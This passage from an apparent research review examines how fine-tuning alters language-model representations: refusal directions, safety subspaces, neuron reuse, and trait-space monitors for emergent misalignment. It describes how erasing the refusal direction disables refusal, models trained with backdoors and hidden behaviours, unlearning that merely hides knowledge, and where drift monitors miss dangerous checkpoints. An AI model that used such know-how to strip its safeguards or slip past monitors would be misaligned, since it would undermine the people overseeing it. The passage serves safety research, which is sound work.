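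A fixed dictionary can also miss changes. If fine-tuning adds a direction that no feature in the dictionary covers, the feature list may stay nearly the same while the reconstruction gets worse. SAE similarity can therefore be too low or too high, and we can't tell by how much without a baseline.

### Three directions against one

To find the main directions of the drift, Chopra subtracted the old hidden state from the new one at each token, removed the average difference, and applied singular value decomposition. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 89% of the variance on the safety data and 68–79% on the other tasks. At layer 22, the top direction accounted for only 17–33%. The drift therefore seems nearly one-dimensional early in the network and spread over more directions near the output, although a few tokens with very large hidden states could produce the same concentration at layer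 7.

He notes that this pattern holds for all three SAE sizes, but it has to, because these percentages don't involve the SAE. Removing the average difference also discards the constant shift that Minder and colleagues found easy to read in narrowly trained models.

To connect a direction to features, he moved 500 of the original model's hidden states one standard deviation along it and counted how many features switched on or off ("flips"). He flagged directions whose average flip count was more than 1.5 standard deviations above that of the other directions. For each flagged direction, he looked up descriptions of the ten features that flipped most often, and GPT-5.4-mini sorted them into seven categories.

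Chopra concludes from these counts that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupts earlier layers. The safety-trained model had 30 flipped features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But he kept ten features for every flagged direction, regardless of how many had actually flipped, so the contrast is between three flagged directions and one. The other tasks each had one flagged direction at layer 7, and at layer 22 they had one (MultiNLI), two (GSM8K), and five (tool calling).

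Having more flagged directions doesn't necessarily mean there are more flips, because the number flagged depends on how unevenly the flips are spread across directions. If one of 20 directions causes 100 flips per token and the rest cause 10 each, the rule flags one direction and the total is 290 flips per token. If three of the 20 cause 30 each and the rest cause 10, the rule flags three directions, but the total is only 260.

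Chopra's more direct measurements contradict his conclusion. Safety training changed layer 22 much more than layer 7, in both the raw states and the SAE's features. At layer 7, SAE similarity was 0.898 after safety training and 0.894 after maths training, so safety training didn't have an unusually strong effect on this early layer.

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* found that "safety neurons" are mostly in self-attention and make up less than 1% of all parameters. Every layer has self-attention, so this finding is not evidence that safety training acts on early layers in particular.

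The categories are also hard to interpret. Of the ten features for safety training at layer 22, four were about reasoning, three about structure, two about code, one was unrelated to the task, and none were about safety. At layer 7, two of the 30 were about safety. Chopra takes results like these as a sign that SFT disturbs features unrelated to the task. To judge that, we would need to know what share of the whole dictionary falls into each category. If a quarter of all features concern code, we would expect about a quarter of the flipped ones to concern code by chance. The share of unrelated features also depends on the SAE. For safety training at layer 22, it fell from four in ten with the smallest dictionary to one in ten with the largest.

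### New functions, or new uses for old ones?

A feature can become more active after fine-tuning without its meaning having changed. This distinction is easiest to state for the neurons in a feed-forward network. Neuron $k$ computes an activation $a_k$ from the hidden state and adds $a_k w_k$ to the residual stream, where $w_k$ is a fixed output vector. For a small update, the network's output changes by

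$$\Delta(\text{output}) \approx \sum_k a_k \, \Delta w_k + \sum_k \Delta a_k \, w_k$$

The left-hand sum represents rewriting, where neurons add something new in the same situations as before, and the right-hand sum represents reuse, where they add the same thing in new situations or amounts. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a more detailed version of this decomposition for the gated networks in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, to compare fine-tuning with steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs.

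*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name John in two unrelated contexts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John. Fine-tuning that made this neuron fire for a third John would reuse it, while fine-tuning that made it add "Mary" would rewrite it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

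In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned open models with the same neuron in the base version. They studied models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. Some had backdoors, behaviours that only a trigger sets off, and some showed emergent misalignment. Others had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and concluded that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. The neurons also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

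Unlearning is training meant to delete dangerous knowledge, but most of the methods tested in one study seemed to hide the knowledge instead. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons in some of the models was enough to make suppressed correct answers the most probable ones again.

Reuse may also explain why training for safety and training for helpfulness can interfere. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the neurons most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for helpfulness, while those for reasoning are distinct. The models became less safe when the researchers activated the shared neurons in the pattern that helpfulness training produces, and less helpful when they used the pattern from safety training.

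The value of these findings depends on whether single neurons are sensible units to study. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single or clearly dominant function. Switching off the weakest 92% of the activations they studied for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest 21.5%, but because the largest has so many more, it needed about 20 times as many in total. A list of the few neurons that changed most could therefore leave out much of what a fine-tuned model does differently.

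Some reuse is also inevitable after light fine-tuning. If training changes an output vector by 1% of its length, the vector turns by at most about 0.6 degrees, so its meaning will hardly change. Shone and Dunlap provide more informative evidence, because they traced trained behaviours to neurons whose functions already existed. Their models had narrow quirks, though, and a long SFT run on millions of varied examples might rewrite more.

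The evidence that fine-tuning rewrites features is weaker than some papers suggest. Chopra describes features as rewritten but uses a fixed SAE, which represents every hidden state in terms of the old features. It can show that those features are active at different times or strengths, which is reuse, but it cannot reveal new ones. Zhao and colleagues infer overwriting from large changes in the last layers, but using existing features differently could change those layers just as much.

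In the HH-RLHF runs by Malhotra and colleagues, LoRA changed only the attention matrices, so the feed-forward neurons' weights, including their output vectors, stayed fixed. These neurons could add to the drift only by responding to the altered attention output.

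## How does fine-tuning build and alter the representation of refusal?

Refusal is a good test of whether fine-tuning creates new representations or reuses old ones, because researchers can find a direction in the hidden states that strongly influences whether a model refuses. Some base models already have a working version of this direction, while in others SFT seems to build most of it. Later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can rotate the direction substantially, but the size of the rotation is a poor predictor of how safe the model remains.

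### One direction or several

To find the refusal direction, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through a model and subtract the average hidden states at one layer $\ell$ and one token position, usually near the end of the prompt:

$$r_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the hidden states stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. These causal tests are needed because the subtraction produces a vector in any model, even one that never refuses. The base models that Malhotra and colleagues trained hardly ever refused, so the vector in those models might reflect little more than differences in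 topic and wording.

The subtraction also always produces one vector, so it can't show that refusal has only one direction. Suppose that, relative to harmless requests, half of the harmful ones shift the hidden state by $(1, 0)$ and the other half by $(0, 1)$. The average shift is $(0.5, 0.5)$. This diagonal direction captures only half of the squared length of either shift, and no request shifts the hidden state exactly along it.

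*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against a single refusal direction, partly because models refuse for different reasons and in different styles. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) credits Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) with showing that refusal spans several orthogonal directions, which they describe as a cone. A cone contains every combination of its edge directions with weights of zero or more. In the example above, the cone would be the quarter-plane between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the single refusal direction would be one line through the middle.

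### One main direction and several smaller ones

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for directions in the change that safety training makes, not in the difference between two sets of prompts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for one epoch to refuse jailbreaks, with harmless requests mixed in. An automatic score for how harmful its answers to jailbreaks were fell from 0.65 to 0.05. They then took the hidden state $h$ at the position of the first generated token before training, and the state $h'$ for the same input after training, and fitted the linear map that best predicts one from the other:

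$$h' \approx Wh + b, \qquad W - I = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top$$

If training changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$. Otherwise, singular value decomposition splits the difference between the two matrices into parts, ordered by size. Pan and colleagues call the leading $v_i$ in each layer the dominant direction.

Pan and colleagues found that after SFT, a single direction accounted for most of the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed to account for most of the change peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one in the last layer. With DPO, it was still rising at the last layer. They conclude that safety training neither adds nor strengthens directions in the early layers. But the count can't go below one, and a large change along a single direction would give the same count as a tiny one. Chopra's safety-trained Gemma also drifted mostly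 along one direction at layer 7 and along many more at layer 22.

In the later layers, the dominant direction predicted well whether the model would refuse. Pan and colleagues interpreted the smaller directions by tracing which words in a prompt activated them. At layer 14, they found these:

| Direction at layer 14 | Words that activate it most | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (dominant) | "divisive", "ideologies" | Harmful subject |
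| 2nd | "imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | Hypothetical framing, which makes refusal less likely |
| 5th | "ChatGPT" | Role-play, which makes refusal more likely |
| 6th | "happy", "help", "imagine" | A known jailbreak that dictates a cheerful opening |

The words come from one handmade prompt, so most of these labels are tentative, but the label for the sixth direction has better support. Removing this direction left the model unable to refuse the matching type of jailbreak but largely preserved its refusals of other types, while removing the dominant direction of layer 25 ended refusal altogether. Safety training had therefore taught the model, in part, to recognise the style of particular jailbreaks.

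Pan and colleagues also report that the components that best predicted refusal were almost perpendicular to the usual refusal direction, which they found by comparing refused and answered prompts. They infer that this direction blends several features, but the formula may offer a simpler explanation. In it, $v_i$ determines which old states training moves, and $u_i$ determines the direction in which it moves them. A direction that picks out jailbreak prompts in the old model therefore need not line up with the direction that separates refusals in the new one. Comparing the refusal direction with the $u_i$ would be a better test.

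Meta had already safety-trained the starting model, so these directions show how fine-tuning extends existing refusal to jailbreaks. A model learning to refuse for the first time could change differently.

### When the direction appears

Labunets compared five published versions of OLMo-2-1B: the base model, the versions after SFT, DPO and a first round of reinforcement learning, and the final Instruct model. For each version, he computed the refusal direction at every layer using 60 harmful prompts and measured how much removing it lowered the refusal rate.

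The base model refused little, and removing its refusal direction made almost no difference. All four later versions refused nearly every prompt. Removing the direction had a clear effect after SFT and a considerably larger one after DPO and reinforcement learning. Yet the SFT model's direction already pointed almost the same way as the final model's and was similar in length.

The base model's result partly reflects the test's design, since removing a direction can barely lower a refusal rate that is already near zero. Labunets notes that the base model could have other refusal mechanisms that his method misses. He also treats the comparison as descriptive, because the stages differ in data and length as well as training method, and he tested each direction on the same prompts he had used to find it.

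Other base models refuse much more often. *Base LLMs refuse too*, another 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction already influenced refusal in the base model, and chat training reinforced it. Evidence from LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, contradicted this pattern. Recent base models may therefore have learned to refuse from chatbot answers on the web, in which case pretraining already includes some imitation of safety-trained models.

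Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a refusal direction from one training stage still works at another. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with Ai2's SFT version and Meta's Instruct version, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity to those of the other two models. A direction separating true statements from false ones, however, stayed very similar from the base model to both trained models. Fine-tuning therefore changed these models' representation of refusal much more than their representation of truth.

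| Model tested | Direction used | Harmful prompts refused after removing it | Harmless prompts refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (refuses 21% of harmful prompts) | its own | 17% | 59% |
| SFT (refuses 99%) | its own | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct (refuses 98%) | its own | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | base | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction generally can't steer the trained models. But one result in the table conflicts with this, because adding that direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts. At least part of the direction could evidently still induce refusal after SFT, even though the SFT model didn't depend on it for its own refusals.

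The table also supports Labunets' finding that the direction matters less after SFT than it does later. Removing the SFT direction lowered refusals by 20 percentage points in the SFT model and by 62 points in the Instruct model. Because the same direction was removed from both, a poor estimate of it can't explain the small effect in the SFT model, so that model's refusals must depend less on the direction. Meta didn't build its Instruct model from Ai2's SFT version, so this comparison is between two training recipes and doesn't show what DPO or reinforcement learning adds.

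The kind of SFT also affects which layers have a strong refusal direction. Nguyen and colleagues measured the length of this direction relative to a typical hidden state. After ordinary SFT, the relative length peaked in layers 22–27 of Llama and 22–30 of Qwen and then declined. After SFT on answers that begin with safety reasoning, it grew gradually with depth and never peaked sharply. These models' later choice between refusing and helping might explain why there is no sharp peak.

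### How repeated openings could produce one direction

Labunets proposes a reason why refusal ends up concentrated in so few directions: most refusals in the training data start the same way. If the correct first token of an answer is $r$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final hidden state is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = \sum_k p_k u_k - u_r$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives token $k$, and $u_k$ is that token's row in the output matrix. A training step moves the hidden state towards $u_r$ and away from the tokens that the model had expected. If every refusal begins with "I", all harmful prompts get a push towards the same vector, whether they concern fraud or explosives.

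He measures the concentration with the stable rank, which is the total squared size of a matrix divided by its squared size along the leading axis. For a table that records the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is the number of refusals divided by the number that start with the most common token. It is 1.33 if 60 of 80 refusals start with "I", and 16 if the refusals are split equally among 16 first tokens.

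To test the idea, Labunets applied single small training steps to the final OLMo model and recorded how the hidden states moved. Training on refusals moved them along the refusal direction, while training on compliant answers moved them the opposite way. The shifts from refusal training had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, close to the stable rank of the harmful prompts' hidden states after subtracting the average hidden state for harmless prompts.

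This match is only suggestive, because the model had already learned to refuse. The test shows that more refusal training would push along the existing direction, but not that the same kind of push created it. Training steps on answers made of random English words also moved the states away from refusal, so the axis could have as much to do with how an answer starts as with harm. A low stable rank is also less informative than it seems, because Labunets didn't subtract the average offset between harmful and harmless prompts. Leaving that offset in can push stable rank towards 1, as it does with effective rank.

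Labunets tested the origin more directly by fine-tuning the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions. He varied only the wording of the refusals, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and compared the models at the point where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Stable rank rose with the number of openings, especially in the middle and late layers. Because the prompts stayed the same, unlike in the earlier comparisons of safety datasets, this is good evidence that repeated openings concentrate the representation, although it comes from one small model and very little data.

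### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no separate part of the network that safety training acts on and that developers could protect, although we might expect one if refusal occupies a few directions. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*.

Their main measure compares the leading directions of two matrices, which can hold either weight changes or hidden states. For each matrix, they keep just enough singular vectors to cover a chosen share of its squared size. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold the $k_V$ and $k_W$ vectors that they keep, then

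$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $\max(k_V, k_W)/d$. For example, it is 0.10 for subspaces of 40 and 410 dimensions when $d = 4{,}096$.

Ponkshe and colleagues first applied the measure to weights. They took the aligned version of each model and fine-tuned one copy on maths problems and another on harmful answers. If a safety subspace existed, they expected the harmful update to overlap most with the update that had originally aligned the model, because the harmful update undoes that alignment. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the largest overlap was between the maths update and the harmful one. That may have little to do with safety, because the maths and harmful updates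 both come from short fine-tuning runs on the same model, while the alignment update covers everything that separates the base model from the aligned one, including its general ability to follow instructions. The researchers repeated the test with models they had trained only on safe answers. The safety update again overlapped more with the maths update than with the harmful one, and this result is harder to attribute to those differences in training.

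Another experiment tested whether the harmful part of an update can be filtered out. The researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay in the leading directions of the alignment update. The models became less harmful but also worse at maths. Keeping only that part of an update improved maths more than keeping a random part of the same rank, and it also increased harmfulness more when the training data were harmful. Weight changes in these directions seem to have the strongest effects, whatever kind of behaviour they affect. This fits the earlier finding that the neurons most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for helpfulness.

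The evidence from hidden states is much weaker. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded the states for 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful text. The states for the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the maths problems. The researchers conclude from this and the weight experiments that safety is not linearly separable in language models.

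However, two sets of states can be perfectly separable even when their subspaces overlap. Suppose all harmful prompts have a value of 1 along some axis and all harmless prompts have a value of −1. Both sets of states lie on the same axis, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign tells them apart. A difference in a single direction also barely changes the measure, even if that direction is important. Two 50-dimensional subspaces that share 49 directions have an overlap of at least 0.98, even if the remaining direction controls refusal. The researchers also don't mention subtracting the average state. If they didn't, the component common to all prompts would raise every overlap.

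Cao and colleagues separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly with a single linear classifier in each model. Some of that success came from differences between the sources of the requests, and the classifiers did worse on requests from other datasets, though still well above chance. A linear direction for refusal can therefore exist inside a space that the model also uses for everything else. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that the weight changes behind safety and general skill are hard to separate by removing whole subspaces.

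### What later fine-tuning does to the direction

Developers often fine-tune a chat model again for their own task, which shifts the refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputed this direction at checkpoints during the instruction tuning of three models. In all three, the direction's cosine similarity to the original fell throughout training, and fastest early on.

Cao and colleagues also found early change in their chat models. In runs that ended with weaker refusal, the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the last token before the answer fell to 50% of its original size by step 25 of 200 and ended at 45%. About nine tenths of the total drop had therefore occurred by step 25, whereas a random walk would have covered only 35% of its final distance. Compliance with harmful requests had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points by then.

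When Cao and colleagues used the original refusal direction instead of their classifier, this separation fell to a median of 43% in models with weakened refusal and to 88% in the others. The separation at the last token of the request itself remained, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to weaken the link between recognising a harmful request and starting to refuse it.

### Does a preserved direction mean a safe model?

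Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models that keep their original refusal direction also stay safe. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three tasks in a row, each with 5,000 examples: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions.

Some runs also used replay, which means mixing older or safety-related examples into the new training data. The replay set had 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers. The model could learn from this set through *exposure*, which trained it to imitate the supplied answers, or *distillation*, which trained it to reproduce the original model's logits for those answers. The researchers trained models with each method alone, with both, and with neither.

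The table shows averages over three task orders. Compliance is the share of 240 harmful requests that the model fulfilled, and over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it declined.

| Model | Training | Cosine to original refusal direction | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | none (original model) | 1 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| | tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
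| | with exposure | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| | with distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| | with both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama | none (original model) | 1 | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| | tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| | with exposure | 0.827 | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| | with distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| | with both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 72.3% |

How far fine-tuning turns the refusal direction does not track how often the model fulfills harmful requests. In Mistral, task training alone turned the direction by about 43 degrees, and the model fulfilled 70% of harmful requests. Task training with exposure turned it by about 44 degrees, and the model fulfilled 1%. Preserving the direction also does not make a model refuse better than it did originally. Distillation kept Mistral's direction almost in place, and the model still fulfilled about half of harmful requests, as it had before fine-tuning.

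The cosine also gives only the size of a turn, not where the new direction points, so two turns of 44 degrees can lead to directions as much as 88 degrees apart. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado don't report the angle between the direction after task training and the direction after exposure, which would show whether the two kinds of training moved it differently. The direction also shrank more with task training alone than with exposure. In Mistral, its length fell from 2.89 to 2.08 with task training alone and to 2.44 with exposure.

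Exposure seems to have changed how Llama refuses as well as how often. Removing the model's current refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after exposure. The gap persisted with three random seeds. The direction still separated the harmful and harmless prompts used to find it, but the model hardly depended on it for refusing. The model may now refuse through several directions, as the cone account would suggest, or through a single direction at another layer. The researchers tested only one layer per model and don't claim to have settled which explanation is right. In a smaller check with Gemma-2-9B, removing the direction also had much less effect after exposure (15%) than after distillation (59%).

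These results seem to conflict with those of Cao and colleagues, but none of their 138 fine-tuned models had trained on new refusals. Across those models, larger increases in compliance were associated with less remaining separation just before the answer, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Without training on new refusals, a model has to rely on its existing refusal mechanism, so damage to that mechanism also reduces refusals. Exposure gives the model new refusals to learn from, so it can become safer even as its refusal direction rotates away from the original one.

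The two studies also measured different things. Cao and colleagues measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along a fixed direction. This distance falls when the model starts to represent harmful requests like harmless ones. The other study's cosine falls whenever the direction itself turns, whatever the cause. The cosine is also a poor guide to compliance across models, even among the runs without replay. Mistral's direction turned further than Llama's, but Llama's compliance rose by 32 percentage points and Mistral's by 17. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that their own measure ranks different fine-tuned versions of one model well, but that a given value doesn't mean the same thing in different models.

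## Do changes in representation predict changes in behaviour?

The distance a model's hidden states move during fine-tuning only weakly predicts how the model will behave. Movement along directions associated with a trait, such as harmlessness or honesty, is a better predictor, but mainly for models trained similarly to those used to develop the predictor. Topological measures have so far shown only that hidden states changed at about the same time as outputs.

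### What a flat refusal rate can hide

Malhotra and colleagues used 60 prompts, with answers capped at 64 tokens, to measure the refusal rates reported earlier (2–3% in the three base models and 8–40% in Phi-3). Two refusals in 60 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 11.5%, so the flat rate in the base models rules out a large rise in refusals but not one of a few percentage points. Noise could also explain Phi-3's lowest rate, about five refusals in 60, but not its highest.

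The base models may also have become less harmful without refusing more. The harmless data contains many evasive answers, and a model that copies them gives less harmful help but doesn't count as refusing. The 64-token limit probably matters less, since most refusals come at the start of an answer.

A result of "no change" is hard to interpret without knowing what the test could have detected. Whenever *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) detects no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed. It also found that fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but the shift affected only some of the dimensions tested and would not have shown up in an overall score.

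### Does the topology move first?

To detect smaller changes in output, Malhotra and colleagues compared the next-token distributions of consecutive checkpoints. Their behavioural velocity is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over the $n$ evaluation prompts:

$$\beta_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \text{JS}\big(P_t(\cdot \mid x),\, P_{t-1}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}, \qquad M = \frac{P + Q}{2}$$

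The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2$, or 0.69, for distributions that have no tokens in common. In the earlier example, the probability of opening with a refusal rose from 1% to 20%. If the model has only two possible openings, the divergence is 0.058. It would be the same if the rarer opening were just another way to start a helpful answer. Behavioural velocity, like topological velocity, therefore shows that something changed but not what changed.

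By this measure, the models' outputs did change during training. The table gives the steps at which H1 velocity and behavioural velocity peaked, in that order. It leaves out TinyLlama because the paper doesn't give this comparison for it.

| Model | Helpful data | Harmless data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 15, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10, 15 | 5, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 5, 10 | 10, 10 | 5, 10 |

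Topology peaked one checkpoint earlier in five of the nine runs and at the same checkpoint in the other four. Malhotra and colleagues emphasise that it never peaked later. But in four runs it peaked in the first interval measured, so nothing could have peaked before it. Topology could have peaked later only in the other five runs, where it peaked earlier in two and at the same checkpoint in three.

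The length of the lead is also uncertain, because the researchers saved a checkpoint only every five steps. A velocity "at step 15" covers steps 10 to 15, and one "at step 20" covers steps 15 to 20. The two peaks in Gemma's helpful run could therefore be almost simultaneous or nearly ten steps apart. Even when two peaks are recorded at the same step, either could have come first by almost five steps. The results still show that the two bursts of change happened close together.

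If topological changes do peak before behavioural ones, the delay needs explaining. A checkpoint's hidden states produce that same checkpoint's outputs, so a change in the states can affect the outputs without further training. The probable explanation is that the earliest changes are in directions that have little effect on the next token.

In Phi-3, topological velocity also stayed elevated for longer than behavioural velocity, partly because of the formulas used to calculate them. For small changes, the Wasserstein distance used for topological velocity shrinks in proportion to the change, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence used for behavioural velocity shrinks with its square. If later changes are a fifth as large as those at the peak, topological velocity falls to a fifth of its peak value and behavioural velocity to about a twenty-fifth.

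### Measuring drift along seven traits

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) aimed to predict a model's behaviour at each checkpoint from its hidden states alone. They studied emergent misalignment, which takes a lot of compute to test for repeatedly because the model has to write answers and another model has to grade them.

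They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it. For harmlessness, one prompt tells the model to refuse dangerous requests and another tells it to help regardless of harm. They combined every system prompt with the same 30 questions and averaged the last-token hidden states on each side. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction $d_t$:

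$$d_t = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\|\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\|}$$

The directions come from the model before fine-tuning and stay fixed. Every ten training steps, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the hidden states and measured how far the average had moved along each direction:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \frac{(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}) \cdot d_t}{\|\bar h^{(0)}\|}$$

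This is the projected drift defined earlier, divided by the length of the starting state, because typical lengths differ about 80-fold between models. Seven numbers then describe each checkpoint $k$.

The researchers fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, using 1,000 examples per run and three random seeds. They used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some answers to harmful requests, and harmless maths problems. They used three others for testing: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations.

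At each checkpoint, the model also answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. An answer below 30 counted as misaligned, and a checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned. If all 72 answers were gradable, a checkpoint needed at least five misaligned answers to count as dangerous. A model whose true rate was exactly 6% would meet that threshold a little less than half the time.

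### One main axis

Most of the drift followed a single axis. In a principal component analysis of the 48 final calibration checkpoints, one combination of the seven traits accounted for 78.6% of the variance. Along this axis, models became less harmless, less helpful and somewhat more power-seeking.

Part of the 78.6% figure comes from the choice of traits. The seven directions overlap, since a system prompt for honesty resembles one for harmlessness, so the same movement tends to show up in several of them. Nghiem and colleagues checked this by replacing each drift with a random one of the same length. In 95% of trials, the main axis then accounted for at most 54.5% of the variance. The real drift is clearly more concentrated than that, but by less than 78.6% alone would suggest. In the full hidden-state space, without the seven traits, the main axis accounted for 37–78% of the variance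 depending on the model, compared with at most about 24% for random drift.

A model's position on the main axis isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous. Two fine-tuned Llama models had drifted almost equally far along this axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%. Their profiles across the seven traits also differed.

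### How well the traits predict misalignment

For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the misalignment rate from the seven numbers. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from the three held-out datasets, 217 of them dangerous. It missed four of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged five safe ones as dangerous. Its AUROC was 0.989, meaning that a random dangerous checkpoint had a 98.9% chance of getting a higher predicted rate than a random safe one.

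The table compares these seven directions with other inputs to the same kind of monitor. For most of these other inputs, it shows the version that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear model | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
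| Main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total size of the average drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven principal components of the drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. Detection therefore depends on what the directions represent as well as how many are used.

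The advantage over unlabelled measures is smaller for ranking alone. The size of the drift has a higher AUROC than either the main axis or the persona vector, and one version of the autoencoder monitor reached 0.975. These measures often ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones, but their alarm thresholds were wrong on new data.

The test was also easy for a measure of the size of the drift, because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints come from the 12 runs on number sequences, which all stayed safe and barely drifted. The other 95 come from runs that became dangerous at some point. All five false alarms were among these 95, before the run had crossed the 6% line, so the false alarm rate in these harder cases was about 5%.

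Choosing the random forest also helped. A second tree-based model missed about as few dangerous checkpoints on the held-out datasets but flagged 11.6% of the safe ones. There was little reason to expect the forest to do best from cross-validation on the calibration data, where the three types of model tested had nearly equal balanced accuracy (70.5–71.7%).

The alarm rarely gave early warning. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before measured misalignment crossed 6%. It went off at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. Its average lead was 0.4 steps, and checkpoints were ten steps apart. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

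### Harmless training moves the traits too

A more demanding test used a fourth held-out dataset, whose answers encourage reckless behaviour in extreme sports. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious alternative. The researchers trained one copy of each model on the reckless answers and another on the safe ones, again with three seeds. After training, the reckless copies gave misaligned answers 7–26% of the time, and the safe copies at most 0.5%.

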